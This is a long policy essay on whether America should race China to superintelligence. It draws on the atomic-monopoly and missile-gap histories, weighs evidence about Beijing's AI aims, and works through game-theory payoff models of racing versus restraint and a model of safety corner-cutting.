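America has had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon before. It was the only country with the atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. The monopoly didn't give America control over the Soviet Union. In 1946 Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. America responded by flying in food and coal.

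America's atomic monopoly may still have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the planes supplying Berlin or invading Western Europe, though nobody can be sure that he wanted to do either. The monopoly was also a smaller advantage than it looked, because America had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947 and about fifty in mid-1948, when the Soviet army was the largest in Europe.

Superintelligence might differ from the atomic bomb in three important ways. First, a superintelligence might help design a better one, which a bomb couldn't do. Second, building more bombs took scarce uranium and plutonium, while a country with enough chips can run a new copy of an AI system at once. Third, the bomb was useful mainly for threatening to kill huge numbers of people, and such threats were hard to believe. A superintelligence might quietly break into a rival's computers and ruin its AI research,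 so that the rival never caught up. America had no comparable way to stop the Soviet bomb short of war.

In another respect, America's position was easier during its nuclear monopoly, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, while China has hundreds today. If America couldn't control a rival that was unable to destroy its cities, it would need a far greater advantage to control one that can.

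The leading country would also have to be willing to use its advantage. A few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted America to threaten the Soviet Union with war while only America had the bomb. President Truman never made such a threat to stop the Soviet programme. He had four years to decide, whereas a government whose AI was briefly 16 times ahead might have four months, without knowing how large its lead was or how long it would last.

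## Whether China is racing for the same goal

The case for American dominance assumes that China's leaders are racing to build superintelligence or soon will be. Truman had little reason to doubt that the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb, but it is much less clear that China's leaders want superintelligence. Chinese companies make some of the world's best AI models, and the government pays for chip factories and sets targets for the use of AI. But a government can do all this without aiming at AGI or superintelligence, and it could want either for economic growth without planning to dominate anyone.

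### What Beijing says it wants

China's main plan for AI is the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Communists and AI* (2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials want AI throughout the economy in a form they can monitor and steer.

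The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Even that is ambiguous, because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks but not necessarily as well as people. The same ambiguity affects one of the most cited pieces of evidence that China is racing for AGI, a call in spring 2023 by the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to develop this kind of AI.

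*An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, presents a debate about such evidence between an imaginary Believer and Skeptic. The Believer says the Politburo must have had human-level AI in mind, because everyone was talking about it after ChatGPT. The Skeptic replies that an article in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, soon explained the term as AI that can do several tasks instead of one. The industry ministry then offered funding under the same heading for data centres with 1,024 AI chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry listed AGI next to the metaverse among its priorities.

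China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If they mean it, they have little reason to think that a lead of a few months would be decisive. Security officials have different concerns. In an essay of 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability first and cyberthreats second, and did not mention human extinction, according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. Such concerns have already slowed Chinese companies. Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to release it.

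Official statements are weak evidence on their own, since a government racing in secret would have good reason to say the same things. According to a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, but he was also courting foreign governments. How China uses its money and chips is better evidence because it is harder to fake.

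### Money and chips

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites a projection that American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. The Chinese company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from all its investors, including in its IPO, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Believer's best example of Chinese state money is a Bank of China programme announced in January 2025, worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, and it also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing.

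The Believer reasonably answers that China is short of large clusters because America won't sell it the chips to build them. If so, the shortage is little evidence of what China wants. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood partly idle. A government determined to reach AGI would probably have brought them together. A year later, Transformer also found no concerted move to centralise computing power.

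Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is even better evidence that China is in no desperate hurry to build AGI, though it may want it eventually. When Trump allowed sales of the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and believed that whoever got it first would rule the rest, would hardly put Huawei's interests ahead of getting the best chips it could buy. The limits make more sense for a country that expects decades of industrial competition and doesn't want to depend on a supplier that has cut it off before.

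Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone, including Americans, to download. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They think Washington's decision to allow any H200 sales to China shows that America hasn't been racing consistently either.

### Evidence for a Chinese race

The evidence on the other side begins with China's 2017 plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But the plan was about leading an industry. At the time, the government was mostly interested in facial recognition, driverless cars and factory automation, and its AI "megaproject" spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects.

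The heads of Chinese AI companies have been much more explicit. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Eddie Wu of Alibaba called it his company's ultimate goal. In November 2025, Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference in China that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, which only makes sense if he expects something close to AGI.

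Within weeks of R1's release, Liang had met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang. According to the Skeptic, the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD, and Liang heard more talk of AI Plus from Li. Company founders may want AGI while the officials who license them want better factories, so China may not have a single aim.

CSET rejects the idea that China has chosen applications over AGI, saying the country has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and supports several routes to it. Besides large language models like DeepSeek's, these include AI modelled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route. If they are right, putting AI into robots and cities would itself be AGI research,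 and AI Plus would look less harmless to American hawks. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* adds that Western companies may have few alternatives if language models never lead to AGI.

This is a serious objection to reading AI Plus as proof that Beijing has no interest in AGI, but it doesn't show that Beijing is racing. Spreading modest sums over several long-term approaches suggests patience. A government that expected a decisive contest in 2028 would probably concentrate on the approach that was working.

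China's pursuit of chip self-sufficiency is also weak evidence that it is racing to build AGI. The third round of its national chip fund was worth $47 billion, but a country under export controls would want its own chips for phones, cars and missiles even if it weren't pursuing AGI. Military uses such as coordinating drone swarms with DeepSeek's models show that China wants a stronger army, which it could get from AI far short of superintelligence.

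ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy, but warned that the debate reflected only the situation in early 2025. It said a sudden concentration of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, could signal a race.

The tone has since changed somewhat. In January 2026 People's Daily published a conversation with the AI researcher Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to "super AI". In June *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with America on self-improving AI. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improvement "a very plain idea".

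The same month, an article in Qiushi, the Party's journal of theory, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on that risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. At least some people near the top of the Party now seem to take superintelligence seriously. But a government that takes it seriously might want to build it, prevent it or control it, and the article neither announced a programme nor called for a slowdown.

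The LessWrong post describes Chinese companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That is one person's impression, though it fits the public evidence fairly well. As of late 2026, despite the change of tone, there was no visible sign of the concentration of money and chips that ChinaTalk was watching for.

### Whether Beijing wants dominance through AI

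Evidence that China's leaders hope to dominate other countries through AI is thinner. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition", a view most American senators would share. In July 2026 a World AI Cooperation Organization started work in Shanghai with the stated aim of helping poorer countries develop AI. It could also give Beijing more say over technical standards and rules. China also gains goodwill abroad from its free models.

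*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin 2026) places China's AI policy in a long tradition of using science for development and state-building. On the available evidence, Beijing wants AI for economic growth, control at home, a stronger military, independence from American suppliers and more influence abroad. Those aims give Taiwan reason to worry, but they fall well short of a plan to use superintelligence to subdue the rest of the world. Beijing might still develop such a plan if it gained the means to carry it out.

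### How the race story spread in Washington

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence, with lasting geopolitical dominance for the winner, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is plausible for the whole story, because Chinese officials hardly ever talk in public about a race for superintelligence and dominance. It is less convincing for AGI alone, because Liang, Yang and Wu have all said that they want it.

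"When the Chips Are Down", a study that Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors finished in April 2026, examines how technology companies and investors had used the race. One of the co-authors based the Transformer article on it. Its earliest example concerning AGI is from 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was only a sales pitch.

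Companies soon used the argument against regulation too. In 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." In its 2025 advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave beating China as a reason to build data centres, put more AI into government and relax copyright. That August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that it says would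 help China gain superiority in AI.

Defence contractors have cited competition with China to ask for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and won large contracts over the same period. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls this framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it helps them win government support. Anthropic cites the competition as a reason to withhold chips from China, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them. Since the same argument can be used to justify opposite policies on chips, it probably persuades people mostly by making them afraid.

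The lobbying doesn't make the argument false, but it is a good reason to look for evidence that the lobbyists didn't produce. People who deny that there is a race may have interests too. Beijing would like Americans to believe it isn't racing, since that would weaken the case for chip controls, and Nvidia would like to sell more chips. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and RAND, two of the institutions it credits with shaping Biden's policy. The history of lobbying explains why so many people in Washington believe in the race, but judging whether they are right requires evidence from China.

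### Judging China by what it can do

Advocates of dominance can grant nearly all of this and still want to race, because Chinese leaders hide their intentions and can change them quickly. Xi often cites "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite while it was still poor. If he ordered something similar for AGI, Washington might not find out for months. On this view, a careful government should plan for what its rival can do and give little weight to what it seems to want.

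This is a respectable rule in military planning, but it doesn't obviously favour racing. Judged by capabilities, China is months behind in models and much further behind in computing power. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who fear China often mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't train a model without chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, despite claims that China is winning back its scientists.

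China's capabilities in five years matter more than its capabilities today, as an advocate would say, but how fast they grow depends on what Beijing decides to spend and build. Anyone who forecasts them therefore still has to guess Beijing's intentions.

The rule also has no natural stopping point. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China America would need to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

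The strongest objection is that acting on the rule could produce the race it is supposed to guard against. A Chinese planner who looked only at American capabilities would see a country with far more computing power and a habit of cutting off supplies. Listening to what Americans say would only add that they want "dominance". Either way, the planner would conclude that China must race. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article for the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná compares this to a security dilemma.

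There is a little evidence that American policy has begun to push China toward a race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening talk of global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. But China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, long before the American controls. Its companies would probably also copy American work on self-improving AI whatever Washington said, because they want to sell good products. American policy can make a Chinese race more likely, but other things could also cause one.

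### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans have twice before raced against a rival who turned out to be far behind. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and refugee physicists feared that Hitler would have the bomb first. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, which looked like the start of a weapons programme. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb wouldn't come in time to affect the war, and its scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

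The Allies couldn't have known this in 1942, and assuming the worst was reasonable, because they were already at war with a government that would certainly have used the bomb. That assumption became harder to justify after November 1944, when an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had done. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had no significant bomb programme. But the Manhattan Project, which had other purposes by then, continued at full speed.

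The missile gap is a closer parallel to the present argument, since America and the Soviet Union were rivals at peace. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, added to the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, tended to give the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In 1961 American intelligence used satellite photographs to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four.

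America deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles anyway. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than America did. The American build-up was surely one reason, though there were others, including the Soviet Union's humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

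Advocates of dominance can point to a mistake in the other direction. In September 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably get the atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. Intelligence agencies can also miss a real race, so the American government can't safely assume that China will stay uninterested in superintelligence.

The United States can look for better evidence before it acts on the worst assumption, as satellite photographs allowed it to do with Soviet missiles in 1961. If China were rushing to build superintelligence using the American approach, it would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. A breakthrough in algorithms would be much easier to conceal, and if it greatly reduced the need for chips, the United States could look at satellite photographs and wrongly conclude that China was not racing.

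## Whether one side's gain must be the other's loss

If the United States can't be sure what China intends, its best choice depends partly on what a wrong guess would cost. "We win, they lose" makes this look simple, because it describes a *zero-sum* contest, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives each outcome a *payoff*, a number showing how much a player values it. In a zero-sum game the two payoffs always add up to zero:

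| | America's payoff | China's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| America wins | 1 | −1 |
| China wins | −1 | 1 |
| Draw | 0 | 0 |

The players in a zero-sum game have nothing to negotiate about. If AI competition were zero-sum, China's wanting a safety agreement would by itself show that the agreement was bad for America.

Some people describe AI as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes a social media post by Hunter Ash, who says of a rival that builds superintelligence first, "They win and you lose." Ash thinks the winner takes everything and that nobody can pause.

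The nuclear rivalry of the Cold War wasn't zero-sum, because both sides could lose a nuclear war. Reagan and Gorbachev acknowledged this in November 1985, when they jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". America also told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a precedent for sharing AI safety research, because no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence.

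Parts of the AI rivalry are zero-sum. Only one country can be first, and when Huawei gains a share of the chip market, other chipmakers lose it. But countries also care about things they can gain or lose together. If a Chinese AI system found a cure for Alzheimer's, Americans would benefit too.

### The prisoner's dilemma

More careful defenders of racing describe a *prisoner's dilemma*, which isn't zero-sum. Researchers at RAND developed this thought experiment in the 1950s, according to RAND's newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The police question two partners in crime separately, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

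Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent how advocates of racing see AI. The first number in each pair is America's payoff and the second is China's.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore *dominant*, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other side does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Anyone who defends racing in this way accepts that both countries would be better off if neither raced.

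Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change the numbers to reflect their objections. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race could end in catastrophe. Each country still does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 1 is better than 0 and 4 is better than 3. Next they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Racing is now no better than restraint against a restrained rival, but it's still better against a racing one. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. This last change makes restraint the better choice when the rival also holds back.

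The result depends mostly on the last change, which assumes that cooperation would go well. They could have reached the same result with a less optimistic assumption. They count the danger of catastrophe against mutual racing but not against racing alone, although a country that rushed ahead by itself could also lose control of its AI. The danger might be smaller without a rival close behind. But if it were large enough to lower the payoff for racing alone to 2, a country would do better to answer restraint with restraint, even if the payoff for mutual restraint stayed at 3.

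They also have an argument that doesn't require raising the value of cooperation. A payoff table treats the rival's choice as fixed, but American racing might provoke China to race too, or convince it that an agreement is hopeless. Suppose, in the table where mutual racing is worth 1, that China has a 20% chance of racing if America holds back and a 90% chance if America races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 to America on average (80% of 3), and racing only 1.3 (10% of 4 plus 90% of 1). With these payoffs, restraint is better whenever American racing would raise the chance of a Chinese race by more than 33 percentage points.

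This only works if China can see what America is doing before committing itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what America should do if China is certain to race whatever America does, but they think no country is certain to do so.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a more detailed model. Two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them develops AGI first, but the other also gains something because AGI spreads. The main result is that countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first outweigh the risks of acceleration. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

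An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first country to build AGI gets 10 and the second gets 4. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect 7. A country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first. AGI from an accelerated programme does some harm to both countries, whoever builds it.

If that harm is 1, a country gets 8 by accelerating alone, which is more than the 7 it gets if both keep to the baseline. Each country therefore accelerates, and each ends up with 6. If the harm is 4, accelerating alone is worth only 5.6, so a country that trusts its rival to keep to the baseline will keep to it too. But if the rival accelerates, a country gets 3 by accelerating and only 2 by keeping to the baseline. Both may then accelerate because each fears the other will, although neither would have accelerated first.

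The RAND model can't show whether anyone should build AGI at all, since one of the countries always does.

### The trust dilemma

When the harm in the example is 4, the game is a *trust dilemma*. Each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Either can leave to catch a hare alone, but the other hunter then gets nothing.

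Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But in that case a rival might attack to stop the project, and an AI that could defeat any army would be a terrible danger if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, they could use it to overthrow their own country's government. So even a country that raced alone would be risking its survival, and it gets only 2 in their table:

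| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

They write that a country should race if its rival does, so the country that holds back alone must get 0 and the one that races alone must get 2. Their printed table, read in the usual order, reverses these numbers. Restraint would then be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

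This game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, because a country could not do better in either one by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, only mutual racing is stable.

How much America has to trust China depends on the payoffs. Let *q* be the probability that China holds back.

- If America holds back, it can expect 10*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 10*q*.
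- If America races, it can expect 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*.

Holding back is better when 10*q* is greater than 1 + *q*, or when *q* is greater than 1/9, about 11%. America should then hold back even if it thinks China is probably racing. Katzke and Futerman don't calculate this threshold, but they argue that it falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with mutual racing, so a far from perfect method of checking on the rival could still be good enough.

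However, the threshold is low largely because of the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, it is 1/3. Katzke and Futerman make holding back alone (0) only slightly worse than a mutual race (1). Someone who thinks that living at the CCP's mercy would be far worse than a race might replace the 0 with −50, which would require America to be at least 86% sure of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race might also end in conquest or extinction, so it can't be much better than defeat. That is reasonable if most races would end that way, but less so if America would probably win safely.

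Promises wouldn't provide the necessary trust either. A country that planned to race would still benefit if its rival held back, with a payoff of 2 instead of 1, so it would make the same promise as an honest country. Each side needs a way to see what the other is doing.

### "Better dead than Red"

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might build superintelligence despite believing that it could end humanity. In their example, America is about to build it, and its leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If they regard those outcomes as equally bad, they will build it, because holding back doubles the chance of disaster.

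The choice can change if extinction is worse than defeat. Suppose defeat counts as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of *k*, and a Chinese project would bring only defeat. America's expected loss is then 0.1*k* if it builds and 0.2 if it doesn't, so holding back is better if extinction is more than twice as bad as defeat. Most people would probably say it is, since a conquered people can survive and its descendants might one day be free.

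A Chinese project could also lose control of its AI. If China's risk of this were 10%, the same as America's, extinction would have to be 2.25 times as bad as defeat before America should hold back, only slightly more than the earlier figure. But if China's risk were 50%, holding back would carry the same 10% risk of extinction as building, plus a 10% risk of defeat, so building would be better no matter how bad extinction was. The case for racing is therefore much stronger for someone who expects China to be reckless than for someone who merely dislikes its government.

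In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing to an adversary as worse than risking nuclear war. They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials in an AI race may reason similarly and accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seems unacceptable. Someone who took the slogan literally would consider extinction less bad than defeat. If American leaders in the example considered extinction half as bad as defeat, they would build even at a 39% risk of losing control.

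Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the Manhattan Project, made the opposite judgement. Some of his colleagues had worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The novelist Pearl Buck, who published the remark in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The 10% risk in the example is over 30,000 times larger. The physicists calculated that the atmosphere wouldn't burn, and the project went on.

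Katzke and Futerman call Compton's position extreme, and their case for cooperation doesn't depend on it. Even a government that cares only about its own country has good reason to avoid human extinction, which would destroy that country too.

### Which game fits

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a simple way to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. Suppose a country building superintelligence alone has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in which it loses *D*, and otherwise gains *W* from winning. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, because building alone is then better than mutual restraint. When (1 − *p*)*W* is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma.

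At a 10% risk, the game becomes a trust dilemma if catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as victory is good. At a 1% risk, catastrophe has to be more than 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect these thresholds, because a country that builds alone can't lose. But the more a country fears losing, the more it has to trust the other side before it holds back, as with the −50 above.

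People can reasonably disagree about these ratios. A reader of the essay commented that victory might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, because the winner could shape the distant future. The reader added that leaders might also hope a superintelligence would keep them alive far beyond a normal lifespan.

The game also depends on what leaders believe. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But Trump, who has called AI takeover a hoax, presumably puts it near zero, and a president who does so will see a prisoner's dilemma at best. Even if Chinese leaders saw a trust dilemma, both countries would still race, the United States because it thought racing was better whatever China did, and China because it expected the United States to race. To avoid this, both governments have to believe in the danger and know that the other does too. Abraham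 and colleagues similarly say that countries will have reason to accelerate until they can coordinate based on shared knowledge of the risks.

The best way to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma is to look at what a country does when it's fairly sure that its rival is holding back. It races anyway in a prisoner's dilemma but stops in a trust dilemma. China wasn't visibly racing to superintelligence in late 2026, yet American companies were still trying to build it. That looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, but there are other explanations. Many people in Washington believe that China is racing, and the American companies are also racing one another. China's behaviour fits neither dilemma well, because in both it should race if it thinks America is racing. Perhaps its leaders don't expect superintelligence to be decisive, or they lack the chips to build it.

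A government's response to a serious offer of mutual restraint would reveal more. In both games, mutual restraint is better than mutual racing, so a government that rejected a fair agreement it could check would probably be playing neither. It might prefer a race, perhaps because it expected to win and saw little danger in winning.

The trust dilemma is probably the better model of a race to superintelligence, at least if superintelligence would be as powerful as advocates of racing say and remains hard to control. The prisoner's dilemma fits weaker military AI better, because if only one country had better drones or cyberweapons, it would gain an advantage with little risk of destroying itself. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect arms control to fail for AI in general and hope for an agreement only on superintelligence.

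### What two-player games leave out

These models treat each country as one player. The RAND model assumes that governments guide their companies' choices, but the American government mostly doesn't. Even if China stopped, OpenAI would still have to worry about Google. Trust is also harder to build among more players. If five companies were each 90% likely to hold back, and decided independently, there would be only a 59% chance that all five did.

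Companies that all want to be careful may still disagree about what is safe. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious decides for everyone. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 40% chance that at least one made the mistake. A 2020 study they cite counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few of those could afford to build a frontier model today. Governments can at least regulate companies at home, but they can't regulate a rival state.

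Real governments also choose more than once. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's original table, a country that cheats on mutual restraint gets 4 points instead of 3 in that round. If its rival responds by racing in every later round, the country then gets 2 points instead of 3 each time. Restraint therefore earns more points overall if the country expects more than one further round. But if cheating won a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner fears, the game would end and the victim could not retaliate.

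In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over many rounds, such as misuse and misalignment, to a series of game models and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Countries can slow down without stopping completely, and a small slowdown requires less trust. Suppose America and China agreed to spend three months testing each new frontier model before using it to build the next one. If China cheated once, America would lose about three months. With a lead of four to eight months, America would still be ahead, provided it discovered the cheating quickly. That lead is why America can risk this kind of restraint. China, which is behind, might want something in return, such as access to more chips.

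Finally, each side may misjudge what the other is doing. In a trust dilemma this can start a race that neither side wants, though it doesn't affect the choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where racing is better whatever the other side does. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, America would hold back if it thought there was a 15% chance that China was holding back, but would race if it thought the chance was 10%. One false intelligence report could lower its estimate by that much. China would then see America racing and start racing too, which would make the report seem correct.

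## How racing affects the safety of AI systems

Whether America and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends largely on how dangerous racing would be. Critics think it would be very dangerous, because a developer in a hurry has less time to test a system and more reason to release it anyway. Rendall and colleagues expect a "race to the bottom" on safety practices and the rules that govern them.

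Competition doesn't always reduce safety. Airlines compete hard and flying is very safe, partly because regulators ground unsafe planes and partly because a crash does the airline great harm. But an AI catastrophe could harm careful developers as much as the one that caused it, so the careless developer would bear only part of the harm.

### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is the best-known mathematical model of the claim that racing makes AI less safe. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

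For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a less skilled team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8. The chance of disaster is then 60%, when it would have been 10% if the more skilled team had won.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a number *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability matters much more than corner-cutting.

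Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. With *n* teams, it depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins and chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second.

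Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. The last formula comes from comparing the second team's expected payoffs from overtaking the leader and from letting it win. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making overtaking worthwhile, so it chooses the level where the two payoffs are equal, *s* = *Δ*/*e*.

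With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

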